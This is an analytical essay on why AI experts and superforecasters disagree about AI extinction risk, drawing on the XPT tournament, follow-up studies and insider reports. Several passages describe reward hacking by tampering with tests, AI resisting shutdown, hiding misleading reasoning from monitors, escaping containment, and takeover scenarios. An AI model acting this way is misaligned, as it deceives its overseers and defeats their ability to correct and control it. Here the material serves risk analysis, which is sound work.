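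One reader replied with a story from 2018. More than a dozen people had told this reader that AI would soon reach a certain milestone. When asked why, they said that many smart people they trusted were saying so. Some of those smart people had heard it from others, including Demis Hassabis, the head of the AI company DeepMind. AI reached the milestone about a year later. They had all reached the right answer by deferring to others, but anyone who treated their forecasts as independent would have greatly overestimated the evidence for it.

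Another reader pointed out that people may not notice when they are deferring. Someone who hears a technical argument for short timelines from a person they admire may think the argument convinced them, when they were persuaded mostly by the speaker's reputation. The arguments they hear may also be one-sided, if the people they talk to don't know or don't mention the counterarguments.

In October 2022, 91 people answered the post's survey about whom they deferred to on AI timelines. The two most common answers were themselves and Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, each at least twice as common as any of the rest. The next most common were Daniel Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky, who are also well-known writers on AI risk. The organisers grouped Cotra, Christiano and Karnofsky together because their views rested on similar assumptions.

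The survey result fits the idea that a few people have a lot of influence, but it provides little evidence about the XPT. The respondents were forum readers who chose to take part, and the survey had no question about how much weight they gave anyone's view. Some may also have overstated how much they thought for themselves, since having one's own view carries prestige in that community.

A member of the forecasting group Samotsvety has argued that a small community has spent years developing the case that AI is dangerous, while no similar community has worked as hard on the case against it. People who find the idea absurd usually work on something else. A newcomer who compares the two sides will therefore find the worried side better prepared, whether or not it is right. Christian apologetics has the same advantage, because far more people work full time defending Christianity than arguing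 against it.

The same forecaster noticed that people often became more worried after moving to the San Francisco Bay Area, where many AI-safety researchers live, and attributed this to social pressure. This is one person's impression, based largely on groups the forecaster knew in the late 2010s. People who move there may also hear better arguments, or may move because they are already becoming more worried. The forecaster still put the chance of an AI catastrophe at around 10%, well above the XPT experts' median for extinction.

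### The influence of published figures

Toby Ord's estimate of one in ten is the most obvious one for many people to have copied. Karger recalled that some XPT experts said they were relying on Ord's book. The tournament's background material on AI also listed seven earlier estimates: four of 5%, Ord's one in ten, a range from 0 to 10%, and 0.05%. Someone who took these as independent opinions would have had good reason to answer about 5%.

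The experts' median of 3% is close to that, but the superforecasters saw the same list and their median was 0.38%. The list can explain the gap only if it had much more influence on the experts than on the superforecasters. That is possible, because many of the experts probably knew and respected the people whose estimates were listed.

Well-known estimates can also lead people to give lower answers. One participant, who put the chance of extinction at about 22%, suspected that others hadn't wanted to go above Ord's figure because they saw it as the most extreme respectable opinion. There may be similar pressure against very low figures. When the philosopher David Thorstad, a sceptic about AI risk, gave a figure of 0.00002% for the period up to 2070, commenters on LessWrong, a forum where many people worry about AI, reacted with disbelief. These are only anecdotes, but they suggest pressure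 towards the middle of the range more than towards high estimates.

### What the experts' disagreements show

All but two of the AI experts' estimates, which were very low, ranged from about 0.1% to almost 100%, a factor of nearly a thousand. If the experts had simply copied one another or all adopted Ord's view, their estimates would be nearly the same.

That rules out wholesale copying, but the experts could still share a large error. Suppose they all start from a risk of one in ten and then adjust it, some dividing by a hundred and others multiplying by nine. Their answers will differ widely, but if they should have started from one in a hundred, they will all be ten times too high.

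The formula for effective numbers gives a rough idea of how much this could matter. If the answers are spread evenly over that range on a logarithmic scale, a typical expert's answer differs from the middle by about a factor of seven. If the experts' errors were independent, the middle of the group would typically be off by a factor of only about 1.5. If their correlation were 0.5, it would typically be off by a factor of seven or eight, about the size of the whole gap between experts and superforecasters. The correlation of 0.5 is an assumption, but the spread of the answers is not evidence that it is too high.

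The most worried participants overestimated other people's forecasts, but this doesn't show that they copied anyone's estimates. People can misjudge what others think even if they formed their own views independently.

### Do superforecasters herd too?

Superforecasters are also a fairly small community, and many have worked in teams and discussed forecasts together for years. If their errors had a correlation of 0.5, the 88 who answered the extinction question would also provide only about as much information as two independent forecasters. The fact that they outnumbered the experts three to one would then be no reason to trust their median more.

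The superforecasters' answers varied even more than the experts' did, so they can't all have copied one another either. But they may have shared assumptions. One superforecaster in the XPT recalled that many others suspected recent progress in AI was the kind of hype that had led to disappointment before. This participant couldn't get them to look closely enough at the technology to see why this time might be different. People who remember the same disappointments can reach low estimates separately and all be wrong for the same reason.

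In 2026, superforecasters' median forecast for the arrival of AGI was much earlier than it had been in 2022, even allowing for a looser definition. So large a shift suggests that many of them had underestimated AI in the same way, but it doesn't show that they had influenced one another, since new evidence would have moved them either way.

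## What do AI experts know that could justify a higher estimate?

AI experts might have good reasons to think that an AI capable of causing human extinction will be built sooner than outsiders expect, or that such an AI would be very hard to control. There is much better evidence that they have good reasons for the first belief than for the second.

### Arrival and danger

FRI's survey after the XPT, in which participants had to assume that AGI arrives by 2070, helps to separate the two. If A is the arrival of AGI by 2070 and X is extinction from AI by 2100, then for any one person

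P(X) = P(A) × P(X if A) + P(not A) × P(X if not A)

If almost all the danger comes from AGI that arrives by 2070, the second product is tiny, so P(X) divided by P(X if A) is roughly the chance that AGI arrives by then.

| | Superforecasters | AI experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction by 2100 | 0.225% | 2% | 8.9 |
| Extinction by 2100 if AGI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% | 6 |
| Implied chance of AGI by 2070 | 22.5% | 33% | 1.5 |

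On these figures, the two groups disagreed much more about how dangerous AGI would be (a factor of 6) than about whether it would arrive (a factor of 1.5). Multiplied together, these differences give the ninefold gap in this subsample.

The split is rough. When FRI asked superforecasters directly, their median probability of AGI by 2070 was 13%, well below the 22.5% that the split implies. Some of the difference may arise because the split leaves out cases where AI causes extinction even though AGI hasn't arrived by 2070. AGI that arrived in 2080 could still cause extinction by 2100, and so could a weaker AI that helped somebody design a pathogen.

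Multiplying a group's median probabilities also doesn't necessarily give the group's median overall estimate. Suppose three people put the chance that AGI arrives at 10%, 20% and 90%, and the danger if it does at 10%, 1% and 2%, respectively. The medians are 20% and 2%, which multiply to 0.4%. But the three people's overall estimates are 1%, 0.2% and 1.8%, with a median of 1%.

A second question in the same survey splits the gap differently. FRI asked about extinction if "transformative AI" arrived by 2070, which it defined as a year in which the world economy was at least 15% larger than in any earlier year. The superforecasters' median was again 1%, but the experts' was only 3%. By this measure, the groups differ by a factor of about three on how dangerous transformative AI would be, and by another factor of about three on how likely it is to arrive. The experts may have thought that the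 economy could grow that fast without AI that replaces human labour, and that such growth would be less dangerous. Only 21 to 23 experts answered, so a few different answers could also have changed either result.

On a logarithmic scale, disagreement about how dangerous AGI would be therefore accounts for between half and four-fifths of the gap for 2100. Disagreement about whether AGI would arrive in time probably mattered more for earlier dates. In the XPT, experts gave a 9% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, while superforecasters gave 1%.

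### Who predicted AI progress better?

The XPT's short-range questions directly test whether experts knew more about how fast AI was improving. The two groups were about equally accurate overall, but the Forecasting Research Institute found a clear difference on the AI questions. The table shows the probabilities each group gave to the results AI systems later achieved on three standard tests and at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

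| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long passages of text) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

AI progress surprised both groups, but it surprised the experts less. If the four results were independent, they would together be about 65 times as probable under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. But the same advances in language models improved all four, so they are far from independent. If they count as a single piece of evidence, the ratio is only between two and four.

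The Olympiad result also has a selection problem. The question asked when AI would win gold, so it could be settled by 2025 only if AI had won by then. If AI had not, the forecasts of experts who expected an early win would not yet have counted against them.

The experts may also have done better on AI because people tend to expect fast progress in their own field, and AI did progress fast. On climate technology, the same tendency made experts less accurate than superforecasters. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 320,000 and experts 600,000.

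Individual superforecasters and experts did no better than two simple formulas, one that predicted no change and one that predicted the current trend would continue. The formulas did well partly because many of the questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. On AI, though, the forecasters who expected more change were more accurate.

AI experts probably knew some relevant things that some superforecasters didn't. One superforecaster who was more worried than most recalled a participant who thought it was a great mystery how an AI could ever understand cause and effect. The superforecaster pointed him to the work of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed a mathematical theory of causation, and the participant began to think the problem might be solvable. Someone who had followed AI research closely would have been less likely to see cause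 and effect as a barrier.

But better knowledge of AI progress can't justify all of the experts' estimate. If superforecasters became certain that AGI would arrive by 2070, they should move to the estimate they gave on that assumption, which had a median of 1%. The experts in the same comparison estimated 2% without assuming anything about AGI. To justify a figure above 1%, the experts would also need to know something about the danger of AI that superforecasters don't.

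### Why experts expect powerful AI to be dangerous

The technical case for danger starts with how developers train AI. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task and gets a score, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely, so developers don't write the system's aims into it directly. If a model earns points whenever a program passes its tests, it can score equally well by fixing the program or tampering with the tests, and developers can't tell from the score which it has learned to do. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that more capable models are better at gaming their rewards, and that this can include getting around safety measures.

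In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* (Christiano, 2026), the AI-safety researcher Paul Christiano argues that such training could lead to worse behavior than cheating. AI agents trained to get as much reward as possible might undermine human control, seek power and hide what they had done, in pursuit of goals that were merely correlated with reward during training. This had long seemed possible in theory, and he thinks recent public incidents show that the risk is more than theoretical.

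An AI system could resist being shut down in pursuit of almost any goal. Whether its task is curing cancer or making money, it can't finish if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that. Researchers call this instrumental convergence, the tendency of systems with very different goals to pursue the same subgoals, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources.

An AI expert on one XPT team gave a more specific version of the argument. An AI would often find it easier to tamper with how it receives its reward than to earn it. People who noticed would want to reprogram the AI or shut it down. A sufficiently capable AI would foresee this, and it could keep its reward only by making sure nobody could interfere.

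Engineers normally find and fix such faults, but this takes time, and rapid self-improvement could leave them with too little. Once AI can do all the work of AI research, each improvement in AI also increases the number and quality of the researchers making further improvements. Christiano thinks this could improve algorithms more in six months than they have improved in the nearly ten years since the invention of the Transformer, the design behind current language models. He calls the evidence very uncertain. The process could stall if new ideas became harder to find or there weren't enough computer chips to test them.

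Loss of control would still have to lead to deaths. The XPT teams described two main ways this could happen. An AI might kill people deliberately because they threatened to stop it, or it might kill them as a side effect of pursuing something else. In one team's example, an AI whose job is to stop metal from corroding lowers atmospheric oxygen. In another team's example, an AI cools the planet because its computers run better in the cold.

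### How the XPT's sceptics replied

Participants with low estimates disputed nearly every step. Some expected developers to build in fail-safes, limit each AI to a narrow job, or use AIs to monitor one another. Others thought governments would regulate AI once it became dangerous, and that nobody would give it control of anything that could kill so many people. One team argued that an AI's speed would add little to decisions about nuclear weapons, because the weapons take time to arrive, and that mistakes in reading the data could be disastrous.

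The sceptics also doubted that intelligence would be enough to win a fight. An AI taking over the world would need chips, mines and robot factories, and people would try to destroy them while they were still vulnerable. The United States, Russia, China, India, Israel and Pakistan all have forces that could help destroy them. Designing a new pathogen would take a lot of laboratory work, and the AI might need the cooperation of the people it was trying to kill. AI could also help the defenders, for example by speeding up vaccine development.

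Even an AI that had defeated humanity might have no reason to hunt down people in remote places. One team compared these people to raccoons, which humans haven't bothered to exterminate because they pose so little threat. A participant also asked why an AI would fight over the Earth when space has far more resources.

The more worried participants answered several of these points. They expected people to hand important systems to AI because it would be efficient and convenient. Armed forces in particular want to respond faster to a suspected nuclear attack. A very capable AI might also invent weapons that nobody has thought of, so the difficulty of killing everyone with existing weapons could be a poor guide to the risk. One team mentioned an earlier forecasting contest in which people underestimated AI progress on most tests but overestimated it on the only one related to safety. This is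 only one result, but it is evidence against the hope that safety research will keep up.

The argument about remote survivors explains little of the gap, because the experts seem to have mostly accepted it. Judging by the medians for 2100, the experts put the chance that a catastrophe would end in extinction only about 1.4 times as high as the superforecasters did. If that factor applies to the sixfold disagreement about the danger of AGI, a factor of about four remains. The remaining disagreement is about whether AGI would kill even a tenth of humanity, which depends on whether the AI would have harmful aims, whether it could escape control and whether people would stop it in time.

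### Are people who know more about AI safety more worried?

People who build AI don't necessarily know these arguments. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with professional or graduate-level experience of machine learning. Most of those he contacted had written papers for a leading AI conference. Of the respondents who gave their occupation, about two-thirds were academics, a sixth worked in industry and a tenth on AI safety.

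Many respondents knew little about the literature on AI risk. When asked about instrumental convergence, 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name, and 21% knew it well or fairly well. Similarly, 58% had never heard of scalable oversight (methods of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors) or had only heard the name. A third were unfamiliar even with the alignment problem, the basic question of how to make AI pursue human values and interests.

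The people least familiar with these ideas were the least worried. Among those who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15% agreed that people can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest. Field found that answers tended to form two clusters. Some respondents saw AI as a tool that people will be able to control, while others expected advanced AI to behave more like an agent with drives of its own.

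Field suggests that many sceptics haven't come across the arguments. If so, the experts' higher estimates in the XPT could reflect knowledge that superforecasters lacked. But the experts may have been worried before they learned the arguments, and the same is possible for the respondents in Grace and colleagues' survey.

The relationship was also weak. Knowing about instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with thinking that catastrophic risks are overstated, so differences in familiarity account for only about 5% of the variation in answers. The worried respondents knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning than the others did. Worry was therefore associated with knowing the writing about AI risk, which is only one part of what "AI expert" might mean.

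The sample also weakens the result. Only about 10% of the 1,090 people contacted replied, and most of the safety researchers came from the fellowship programme that supported the study. Field's average answers for safety researchers are all multiples of one-seventh, which suggests there were only seven of them. A few people who were very worried and very familiar with the terms could have produced much of the correlation.

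Field's survey included an experiment that is better suited to finding a cause. He randomly assigned each person one of four short passages to read. Three warned about AI or other technologies, including one by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, and the fourth was a news article that didn't mention extinction. Afterwards, people were slightly more concerned about AI, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. This is only weak evidence against Field's explanation, because five minutes of reading is a poor substitute for years of study and the experiment was small. No more than 87 people finished it, or about 22 for each passage, so it could have detected only a large effect.

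The experts surveyed also disagreed about how and when AGI might arrive. The survey defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. Only 27% agreed that existing methods could produce it, and 42% agreed that it was too far away to be worth worrying about.

### What people inside AI companies can see

Staff at the leading AI companies have evidence that almost nobody else has, because they work with models months before release. In September 2026, several of them estimated that the danger was very high. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, as putting the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. The median AI expert in the XPT gave 1.1% for extinction by 2050, so Hubinger's figure is more than nine times as high for a period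 that ends 14 years earlier.

Hubinger was supporting Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic to warn the public. Samuel Marks, another senior researcher there, added that more senior employees are generally more concerned. This could be because they have more access to unreleased models and are alarmed by what they see. But worried people may also be more likely to take these jobs, and years among worried colleagues could make employees more concerned.

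Two months later, more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI described employees' worries. Mills reports that many employees no longer believed their companies' strongest models could be released safely. The models had been difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. Some hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them, which would make harmful aims harder to detect.

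This evidence is directly relevant to whether AI will pursue its own aims and evade control, but the insiders disagree about what it implies. Some think the problem can be fixed, while others want their companies to stop training new models. Several employees also said that executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were, which seems at odds with Marks's claim that concern increases with seniority.

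Outsiders have little way to check any of this. Critics accuse the companies of exaggerating the power of their products to raise their valuations and invite regulation that would protect them from competitors. Axios wrote that it would be reckless to ignore the people who had seen the models, but also called their warnings "impossible to validate or appraise". Hall reports in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* that security specialists saw the known incidents as a reason for tighter oversight, not panic.

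The testing group METR, which is not part of an AI company, has seen some of the private evidence. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes assessed Anthropic's claim that its models posed little risk of causing a catastrophe by pursuing the wrong aims. Their best guess was that the claim was true of the models Anthropic had in July, mainly because the models weren't capable enough, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. A risk that is low for this reason will rise as models become more capable, unless something else changes.

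The private evidence also made the reviewers somewhat less confident in Anthropic. Examples that the company had left out of its public report led them to think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would assume. This is a small but clear case of inside knowledge justifying more worry. The review was fairly quick and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have blocked or redacted the review but did neither.

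METR got much more access for a later study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have passed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. This time Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help competitors. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), much of that evidence could be interpreted in several ways, and Anthropic's own researchers were also very unsure how to read it.

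A high estimate can rest largely on public evidence. Christiano put the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, and the reasons he gives come largely from published research and public incidents. He appears to mean the risk of an irreversible loss of control rather than extinction, though he thinks most people could die if it happened. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) describes him as a longstanding believer in gradual, safe progress, which makes his alarm harder to attribute to a habit of expecting the worst. But Christiano said his numbers were "not a claim to have a model that produces precise or stable estimates".

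To raise a superforecaster's estimate from 0.38% to 3%, such warnings would have to be about eight times as likely in a world heading for extinction as in a safe one. AI-safety staff were warning about extinction long before these models existed, so they would probably have sounded worried in 2026 either way. To use invented numbers, if the chance of warnings like these was 90% in a world heading for extinction and 45% in a safe one, they would only double the estimate, to about 0.76%. The failed attempts to contain models should count for more than the warnings, because such failures are less likely if AI is easy to control.

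None of this can explain the gap in the XPT, because the tournament closed in October 2022, before the models that alarmed employees in 2026 existed.

### Knowing AI and knowing how civilisations end

Even perfect knowledge of how AI works would leave much of the question unanswered. A forecast of extinction also depends on how governments, armies and companies would respond to a dangerous AI, and on what it would physically take to kill billions of people. Training neural networks gives someone no special knowledge of biological weapons or military strategy. Superforecasters have a better claim to expertise on the political questions, because these are much like the ones they forecast accurately to become superforecasters.

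Joe Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI, which some XPT participants used as a template for their forecasts, shows where technical knowledge helps. Carlsmith gave a 65% chance that it will become possible and affordable to build AI systems that can plan and seek power. If it does, he gave an 80% chance that there will be strong incentives to build them. Given both, he gave a 40% chance that safe versions will be much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive to use. Given all three, he gave a 65% chance that some of the systems will seek power in ways that do enormous damage, such as more than a trillion dollars' worth. Multiplying these gives about a 14% chance that all four happen.

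AI expertise bears on at least three of those steps, but a trillion dollars of damage is still far short of extinction. To cause extinction, the AI would have to defeat every attempt to stop it and then kill nearly everyone. Nobody has observed either of these things, so neither AI experts nor superforecasters have been able to learn from their mistakes about them. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) says there is "no scientific way to determine the odds".

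Dividing the question into steps doesn't solve this problem. One XPT participant suspected that people who can't really picture a step give answers closer to 50%. Six answers of about 60% multiply to roughly 5%, whatever the questions are, and 5% looks like a considered estimate. An expert who had good reasons for the first few numbers and guessed the rest could easily arrive at the same figure.

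Superforecasters aren't experts on the end of civilisation either. They are used to forecasting elections, wars and prices, which might have little in common with a conflict with a machine that plans better than any human.

How much an AI expert's technical knowledge could raise a superforecaster's estimate depends on why that estimate is low. Take two superforecasters who both put the chance of extinction at 1% if AGI arrives. The first thinks AGI is 50% likely to escape human control, but that only one escape in fifty would lead to extinction. Learning from an AI expert that escape is certain would raise this estimate to 2%. The second thinks escape is only 2% likely, but that half of all escapes would lead to extinction. The same information would raise this estimate to 50%. The XPT's rationales contain both kinds of reasoning, but the tournament had no separate question on the chance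 of escape, so the forecasts don't show which kind was more common.

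## Would the groups agree if they spent longer on the arguments?

Superforecasters may have given low estimates in the XPT because they had hardly looked at the case for worrying about AI. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2024) quote the blogger Scott Alexander, who suspected that many participants were meeting the arguments for the first time. He doubted that even a smart person could absorb them in a couple of months while also discussing a dozen other questions. If he was right, superforecasters who spent much longer on the arguments should raise their estimates. AI experts might also lower theirs if they spent more time with thoughtful sceptics.

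### How much arguing happened in the XPT?

The Forecasting Research Institute reported that few people changed their minds during the XPT, even among the most active participants. If lack of engagement were the main reason the groups disagreed, the most active participants should have changed their minds the most. But even they may not have engaged much with the arguments, since several participants remember very little real debate.

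One participant said people hardly argued in their part of the tournament, and most superforecasters there never engaged with the arguments in any depth. Another blamed fatigue. By the time superforecasters and experts met in the merged teams, they had been forecasting for months, and FRI no longer required them to post on the forum. Still, this participant thought biases on both sides mattered more than fatigue. A third saw comments and chat messages dwindle as the tournament went on.

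Some of the worried participants also argued their case poorly. One had spent so much time on LessWrong that he had mostly forgotten that smart people could think recent AI progress was hype, and he wasn't ready to explain why he disagreed. He also didn't notice anyone in the tournament with substantial expertise in machine learning. People who were frustrated with the XPT may be more likely to write about it, but their accounts suggest it was a weak test of whether the groups would agree if they spent longer on the arguments.

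### The 2023 follow-up

FRI designed its follow-up study, which ran in April and May 2023, to get more engagement from fewer people. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. FRI chose 11 sceptics who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the XPT and had explained their forecasts well. Nine were superforecasters and two were experts. The other 11 participants were researchers who worked on AI safety or knew the subject, and FRI expected them to put the risk above 10%.

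The sceptics first read Holden Karnofsky's series of essays on why AI could make this the most important century in history, and other material that Open Philanthropy's staff recommended. For eight weeks the two groups argued on an online forum, where moderators started threads on the main disagreements. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side and tried to summarise that person's views. Most of the sceptics also attended three question sessions with specialists from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the median worried participant.

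Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or an unrecoverable collapse by 2100.

| | Median at start | Median at end | Mean at start | Mean at end | Range at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Worried participants | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% | 2.4% to 55% |

The medians ended about five percentage points closer together, but the sceptics' arguments probably did little to narrow the gap. Six worried participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of the six said they did so because governments and the public were taking the danger more seriously, or seemed likely to regulate AI. OpenAI had just released GPT-4, and the reaction had surprised them. One of these three held the worried group's median estimate, and that person's move from 25% to 20% accounts for the whole fall in the median.

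Two of the others gave reasons more closely related to the debate. One had found that the record of humans wiping out related species was less bleak than they had thought. The other lowered their forecast from 65% to 55% after giving more weight to futures in which AI takes over but people survive, at least for a while.

Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates, four lowered them and one corrected a typo. One went from 0.4% to 1.1%, partly out of concern about a period in which AIs have growing control over people but aren't yet clearly superior to them. Another noticed that they saw a 50% chance of events in the next seven years changing their forecast, almost certainly upwards. This was inconsistent, because a forecaster's estimate today should already be the average of the estimates they expect to hold later. The sceptic multiplied their forecast by ten, though it remained tiny.

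### Did the two sides understand each other?

At the end of the project, participants listed the three arguments they thought were best on each side. Rosenberg and colleagues found that the lists matched well. Sceptics knew that the worried group thought AI was progressing fast, alignment was difficult, and competition would make companies careless. Worried participants knew that the sceptics thought killing everyone would be very hard, and that they distrusted theories without real-world examples.

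As a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary pointed out, the sceptics did miss an important argument on the worried group's own list, that humanity will survive only if many things go right. One of the sceptics' main arguments was the reverse, that extinction requires many things to go wrong. Which of the two a forecaster uses can determine the estimated risk. If five events each have a 70% chance of happening, the risk is 17% when extinction requires all five and 83% when survival requires all five.

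Summarising an argument also takes fairly little understanding. A student can list the main arguments for a theory without seeing why anyone believes it. Rosenberg and colleagues accept that deeper understanding might take longer, and some participants complained that the other side had misunderstood them. The researchers describe the evidence against lack of engagement as an explanation for the disagreement as "moderate" in their summary but "strong" in their conclusion, and "moderate" seems more accurate.

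### Would events by 2030 settle it?

The second hypothesis was that the groups disagreed because they expected different things to happen in the next few years. To test this, participants looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change their estimates of the risk. Participants and FRI came up with about 250 ideas. For the most promising ones, participants estimated how likely the event in question was to happen by 2030 and what their estimate of the risk would be if it did.

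The best crux for bringing the two sides together was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could devise ways to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down in the real world. Rosenberg and colleagues ranked all 121 possible pairs of one sceptic and one worried participant by how much this crux would reduce their disagreement. The table shows the answers of the pair in the middle of that ranking.

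| Chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Sceptic | Worried participant | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current estimate | 0.2% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| If testers find these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| If they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

The sceptic gave testers a 15% chance of finding the abilities, and the worried participant gave 31.5%. Averaging the two on a scale of odds gives about 22%, so the difference they should expect after learning the answer is

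0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2 ≈ 21.6

That is about one percentage point less than before. Rosenberg and colleagues, who measured disagreement slightly differently, put the reduction at 1.2 points, or about 5%. For this pair, the difference would shrink only if testers didn't find the abilities, because the worried participant's estimate would then fall. If testers did find them, both estimates would rise, but the worried participant's would rise much more.

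The sceptics' low estimates also limited how much they could expect any crux to raise them. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can give at most a 10% chance to an event that would raise their estimate to 1%, because 10% of 1% is 0.1%. A sceptic who expected to be persuaded by 2030 would need to have a higher estimate now.

The two sides also wanted different kinds of evidence. If researchers found a theoretical solution to the alignment problem, the median worried participant's estimate would fall to 2%, but the median sceptic's would stay the same. Sceptics cared more about demonstrated harm. The median sceptic's estimate would rise from 0.1% to 1.3% if AI killed large numbers of people in one disaster and then more in another. For each group, the most informative question about the years to 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered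 said it would make no difference to them if at least three of five named alignment researchers halved their estimates of the risk.

Participants didn't even agree on whether some evidence should raise or lower their estimates of the risk. If the world economy grew by more than 15% in a single year before 2070, ten people would raise their estimates of the chance of existential catastrophe, eight would lower them and four wouldn't change them. Some saw such growth as a sign of dangerously powerful AI, and others as a sign that people had managed to control it.

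People may also be bad at predicting how they would react. After about ten minutes' thought, the median worried participant said the two growing disasters would put their estimate at 37%. When FRI asked a similar question and gave people about an hour, the median was 17%. Worried participants often said particular AI policies wouldn't change their estimates much, but three of them lowered their estimates that spring because of the political reaction to AI.

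Rosenberg and colleagues concluded that the near-term questions they tried didn't explain most of the disagreement. They didn't ask what people would think if several of the events in those questions happened, so several together could have a larger effect than the results for any single question suggest.

### A thousand years

The study found much more support for the third hypothesis, that the groups had different expectations for the longer term. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance, and the median worried participant an 88% chance, that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work. But the worried group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

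Sceptics gave several reasons for expecting such a long delay. The last few per cent of mental tasks might include important ones that still needed people, as had happened with self-driving cars. An AI would need robots to gain power over the physical world, and robots might improve much more slowly than software. People might also find the most powerful systems too expensive, or decide not to use them widely.

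The groups came closest to agreeing when FRI asked about severe harm from AI over the next thousand years. Severe harm included extinction, the loss of more than half the population, and a fall in typical well-being below 4 on a 10-point scale.

| Median chance that AI first causes severe harm | Sceptics | Worried participants |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
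| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| Never in the next thousand years | 70% | 60% |

The last row implies a total risk of 30% for sceptics and 40% for worried participants. The sceptics' first three figures add up to nearly 40% rather than 30% because each median can come from a different person.

The groups may disagree about which harms to expect as well as when. The question about later centuries covered all the severe harms together, so the sceptics may have been thinking mostly of misery or a smaller population. Both groups' answers for this century suggest that the kind of harm matters a lot. The worried group's median for AI intentionally causing extinction by 2100 was 12%, and the sceptics' was about 0.02%. For people using AI to make life miserable, for example through a surveillance state, the sceptics' median was higher, at 4% compared with the worried group's 2%.

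The fourth hypothesis was that the groups had different worldviews, including different starting presumptions about how fast the world changes. Rosenberg and colleagues thought this was probably part of the explanation. Worried participants were more willing to trust a theoretical argument with several steps, while sceptics thought the world was too complicated for such arguments to predict well. But the study covered only AI. As one reader of FRI's summary objected, this is a difference in worldview only if the worried participants also trust such arguments on other subjects. If they trust them only about AI, they may be making an exception for a conclusion they already hold.

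### Superforecasters who reviewed a detailed argument

In a separate project, superforecasters reviewed Joe Carlsmith's report on the risk from power-seeking AI. Open Philanthropy, which employed Carlsmith, recommended a $231,000 contract with the forecasting company Good Judgment for the review. Twenty-one superforecasters worked through the report separately in September 2022 and gave probabilities for each step of its argument. They then discussed the questions with other superforecasters on a shared platform and made final forecasts in May 2023.

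In the table, each step after the first assumes that the earlier ones have happened, and everything has to happen by 2070.

| Step | Carlsmith | Superforecasters, September 2022 | Superforecasters, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building AI that can plan and seek power becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 67.5% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than dangerous but attractive ones | 40% | 50% | 58% |
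| Some systems seek power in ways that do enormous damage | 65% | 30% | 25% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 13.5% | 5% |
| That loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 40% |
| All six | 5% | 0.3% | 1% |

By May 2023, the superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about each of the first three steps. The product of their probabilities for those steps is twice Carlsmith's, but the product for the last three is about a fiftieth of Carlsmith's. The superforecasters therefore reached a low figure mostly because they doubted that dangerous systems would do so much damage and that people would fail to stop them, not because they dismissed powerful AI or the difficulty of making it safe. The final step is also partly a moral judgment about whether a future in which AI holds power could still be good.

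The overall estimate rose from 0.3% to 1% over those eight months, which is some evidence that more time and discussion can raise superforecasters' estimates. But new people had joined, and the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 may have changed some minds. Even the higher figure was a fifth of Carlsmith's. Expertise didn't clearly lead to more worry. The ten original reviewers whom Good Judgment classed as AI experts gave a median estimate of 0.15%, although three of them gave 5% or more.

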